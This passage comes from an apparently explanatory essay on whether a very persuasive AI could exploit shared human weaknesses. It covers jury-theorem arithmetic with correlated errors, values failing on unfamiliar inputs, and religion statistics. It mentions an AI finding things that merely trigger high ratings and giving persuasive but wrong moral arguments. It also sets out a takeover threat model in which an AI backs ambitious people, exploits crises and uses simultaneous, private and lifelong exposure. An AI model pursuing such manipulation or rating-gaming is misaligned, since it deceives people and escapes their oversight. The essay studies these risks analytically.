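This calculation assumes that everyone is exposed to all five exploits and that none of them makes people less likely to accept the conclusion. It also assumes that the exploits succeed independently of one another, which is a strong assumption if some people are harder to fool in general. Suppose a fifth of the population resists everything, and each exploit moves 75 percent of the rest. Each exploit still moves 60 percent of the whole population, but no number of exploits can move more than 80 percent.

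Relapse weakens the result differently. Suppose the exploits arrive one after another, and half of those who hold the conclusion give it up before the next one arrives. If *x* is the share who hold it just after one exploit, the share just after the next is

0.6 + 0.4 × *x*/2

The table compares these cases. The last column shows how many people hold the conclusion just after the latest exploit.

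| Exploits so far | Moved at least once, independent | Moved at least once, a fifth resist everything | Hold the conclusion, half relapse each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 75% |

If persuaded people can relapse, 99 percent of people still hold the conclusion at some point, but never more than about 75 percent hold it at once. If nobody then renewed the effort to persuade them, half of those holding it would soon give it up.

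A persuader may not need to win over 99 percent of people, though. If people tend to follow one another, 75 percent who stay persuaded could put heavy pressure on the rest.

### Why more judges may not help

If people catch one another's mistakes, we might expect a false idea to fail once enough of them have considered it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave a mathematical version of this expectation in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. For example, if 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

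*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) shows how implausible the result becomes for large groups. If 100,000 voters were each right 51 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong only about once in eight billion decisions. The paper attributes this to the assumption that voters make their errors independently. Suppose a government in 2007 had asked many economists, each in a separate room, whether a recession was coming. If they had all read the same misleading accounts of the banks' health, most would have made the same mistake. Weather that gave them all headaches could also have linked their errors.

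A shared exploit would link errors too. If it misled every judge on a fifth of questions, the majority could be right on at most 80 percent of all questions, however many judges there were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts this limit as "the group cannot beat the facts". With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time on the other four fifths, or 78 percent overall. Adding judges would only bring that 98 percent closer to 100.

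An exploit can do this without fooling every judge. Suppose that, on a fifth of questions, each judge has an independent one-in-five chance of falling for it. Judges who would otherwise be right 60 percent of the time are then right only 48 percent of the time on those questions (80 percent of 60 percent). Because that is below half, the majority of a very large group almost always gets them wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right across all questions.

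| Number of judges | No exploit | Exploit fools everyone on a fifth of questions | Exploit fools each judge with a one-in-five chance on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 78% | 85% |
| 1,001 | Over 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 10,001 | Over 99% | 80% | 80% |

In the last column, a group of 101 does better than a group of 10,001 because a small group sometimes gets the tricky questions right by luck, while a very large one hardly ever does. If judges are normally right 60 percent of the time, an exploit that fools more than one in six of them is enough to make the majority of a large group choose the wrong answer.

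Discussion could make a big difference to the last column, because most of the judges haven't fallen for the exploit and some might be able to explain the trick to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a way for people to share the sources of their judgements, which helps most when those sources differ. If the exploit has fooled everyone, nobody has the missing information, and discussion might make people more confident in the mistake because they would hear it from everyone they asked.

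All these calculations assume that each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on how people vote. Like the earlier test of whether a belief is off track, they apply to values only if there is a moral truth to get right.

### When human values meet unfamiliar inputs

People might share a flaw even if nobody has tried to exploit it. Image classifiers work well on pictures like those they were trained on but can fail badly on others. Some AI safety researchers suspect that human values have the same weakness, leading to sensible judgments only in a fairly narrow range of situations and perhaps to nearly random ones outside it.

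An AI that sincerely tried to help could then do harm. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adjust, or invent entertainment far more addictive than today's games and social media. If it searched for whatever people said they liked best, it might find things that merely trigger a high rating, much as the algorithm described earlier found changes that make a classifier mislabel pictures. If asked for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

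Deliberate manipulation may also be easier than defence. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the intended value and use the result to improve the next attempt. A defender has no test that simple, because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Blocking all outside messages would keep out manipulation, but also anything that might improve a person's values. That loss would matter a great deal to someone still unsure what to value, though little to a fanatic who is already certain.

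One critic of the comparison replied that people, unlike classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are unreliable. Such reasoning has worked in conditions very unlike those humans evolved in, while a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it gets right. A defender agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but answered that wishful thinking can mislead both in the same direction, and suggested that cults already exploit this.

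Another critic thought that reasoning was the greater danger. A grand theory of society might seem to require killing a whole class of people, and gut feeling might stop someone from acting on it. If people differ in whether they trust their reasoning or their gut, an exploit that works through only one will fail on many of them.

A third objection is that a person's values can't be wrong in the way a classifier's labels can. A classifier that calls a cat a toaster is wrong about the cat, but there may be nothing for someone's deepest values to be wrong about. Defenders of the comparison answer that a value someone learned as a child, or can support with careful philosophical reasons, still seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

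They add that the failure may come earlier, in how people understand a situation. For example, an ineffective charity may attract donors by misleading them about how much they are helping. The donors' values can be sound in this case, so the objection doesn't apply.

People may recognise a mistake later, or with help, that they couldn't see at the time. This possibility is missing from the argument that the problem is either solvable or hopeless. On that argument, if people can recognise the inputs on which their values fail, an AI that understood them well could avoid those inputs, and if they can't, nobody could ever identify the failures. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, however, many participants accepted an AI's false case and then rejected it after a second AI rebutted it. Capture would be dangerous largely because it could prevent people from hearing such rebuttals.

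### Rival ideas and the reach of religions

Religions give a rough historical test of how far one set of ideas can spread. Several have had many centuries to grow, helped by missionaries, schools and sometimes armies, yet none has most of humanity as followers. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), which draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources, reports that 28.8 percent of the world's people were Christian in 2020, 25.6 percent Muslim, 24.2 percent unaffiliated, 14.9 percent Hindu and 4.1 percent Buddhist. These figures overstate the reach of any single doctrine because they group Catholics with Protestants, for example, and Sunni with Shia Muslims.

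Nearly all people may still share some weakness or need. About 76 percent of people identify with some religion. If religions all appeal to the same human need for meaning or company, they compete to satisfy it and divide the population between them. An exploit that works on nearly everyone, and that anyone can use, may split people into rival camps in the same way instead of moving them all to one conclusion.

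Within countries, by contrast, people mostly share a religious category. Tong (2026), in *Religious Diversity Around the World*, reports that one category includes at least half the population in 194 of 201 countries and territories, counting the unaffiliated as a category. In 43 of them, at least 95 percent of people belong to one religious group, and in Yemen, Afghanistan and Somalia, the figure is 99.8 percent or more. One set of ideas can therefore reach nearly everyone in a country, though the figures count how people identify, and some may not believe.

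Persuasion explains only part of this. Most people keep the religion they grew up with, and the recent growth in the number of Muslims comes largely from a young population and high birth rates. Adults who already have a religion are much harder to win over than children who don't yet have one. So the limited reach of religions is better evidence of how hard it is to convert adults with rival ideas than of what would happen if everyone grew up with the same idea.

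Large majorities can also shrink quickly. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of Christians fell from 78.3 to 64.0 percent in the United States and by 20 percentage points in Australia. Pew Research Center compared the childhood and current religions of adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories. For every person raised without a religion who had joined one, 3.2 had left religion altogether. Even an identity that most people acquire in childhood and share with most of their neighbours needn't be permanent, though the figures don't show whether those who left were correcting a mistake or making one.

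### Can a society react in time?

People who doubt that a very persuasive AI could take over a society often point out that societies resist. An attacker can suddenly take control of a computer, but people notice strange events, warn one another and change their behaviour. Anyone who gains power also creates rivals who want to limit it, and people may have the evolved vigilance described earlier.

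Others reply that no persuader has to win over a whole society. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained enormous power over a country without first convincing everyone in it. An AI could support many ambitious people, then shift its resources to those who made progress. It could wait for a crisis to create an opening, as the First World War did for Lenin. It could also bring together discontented people who would never have trusted one another without an intermediary.

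Doubters answer that dictators depend on luck, force and other powerful people, and that cult leaders have used drugs and isolation as well as words, so their success is weak evidence of what an argument can do. No dictator has controlled most of humanity, either. These are good reasons not to treat dictators as proof of a shared exploit. But a ruler who takes power by other means can close newspapers and rewrite schoolbooks. Persuading a few thousand people who run institutions could therefore lead to the capture of millions who were not persuaded at first.

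How well a society can react depends partly on whether people meet the exploit gradually or all at once. Suppose a fraud reaches 1 percent of people a day, and on the tenth day the early victims' complaints lead to a public warning that works on everyone who hasn't yet met it. Only about 10 percent of people will have been exposed. If the fraud reaches everyone on the first day, the same warning comes too late. *Simultaneous exposure* therefore removes the protection that early victims' complaints give to people who haven't yet been exposed. That protection also depends on the early victims realising that something is wrong, which they may never do if the exploit has changed what they want.

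*Private exposure* makes a pattern of persuasion harder to see. Anyone can criticise a speech on television, but if millions of people talk separately with the same persuader, each may believe they changed their mind on their own. Privacy can also slow an idea's spread, because people who wait for others to act first won't know how many have already been persuaded. Yet Centola's participants saw only their own partners' choices, and the new name still spread through their groups once enough committed people were using it.

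*Lifelong exposure* to an idea leaves people with no earlier view to return to. The persuasion experiments described earlier measured how far opinions moved from a starting point, and in many cases those opinions later drifted back. Constant repetition also gives believers less time to lapse. In the example where 60 percent fall for each new exploit, suppose only 5 percent of believers lapse between exploits, instead of half. The share who hold the conclusion just after each exploit then settles at about 97 percent instead of 75, provided that nobody resists every time.

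Many people leave the religion of their childhood, but most of them live where they can meet people who believe something else. Even in Pakistan, where 97 percent of people are Muslim, the other 3 percent number in the millions. A global idea that reached every child from birth could leave far fewer outsiders to learn from.
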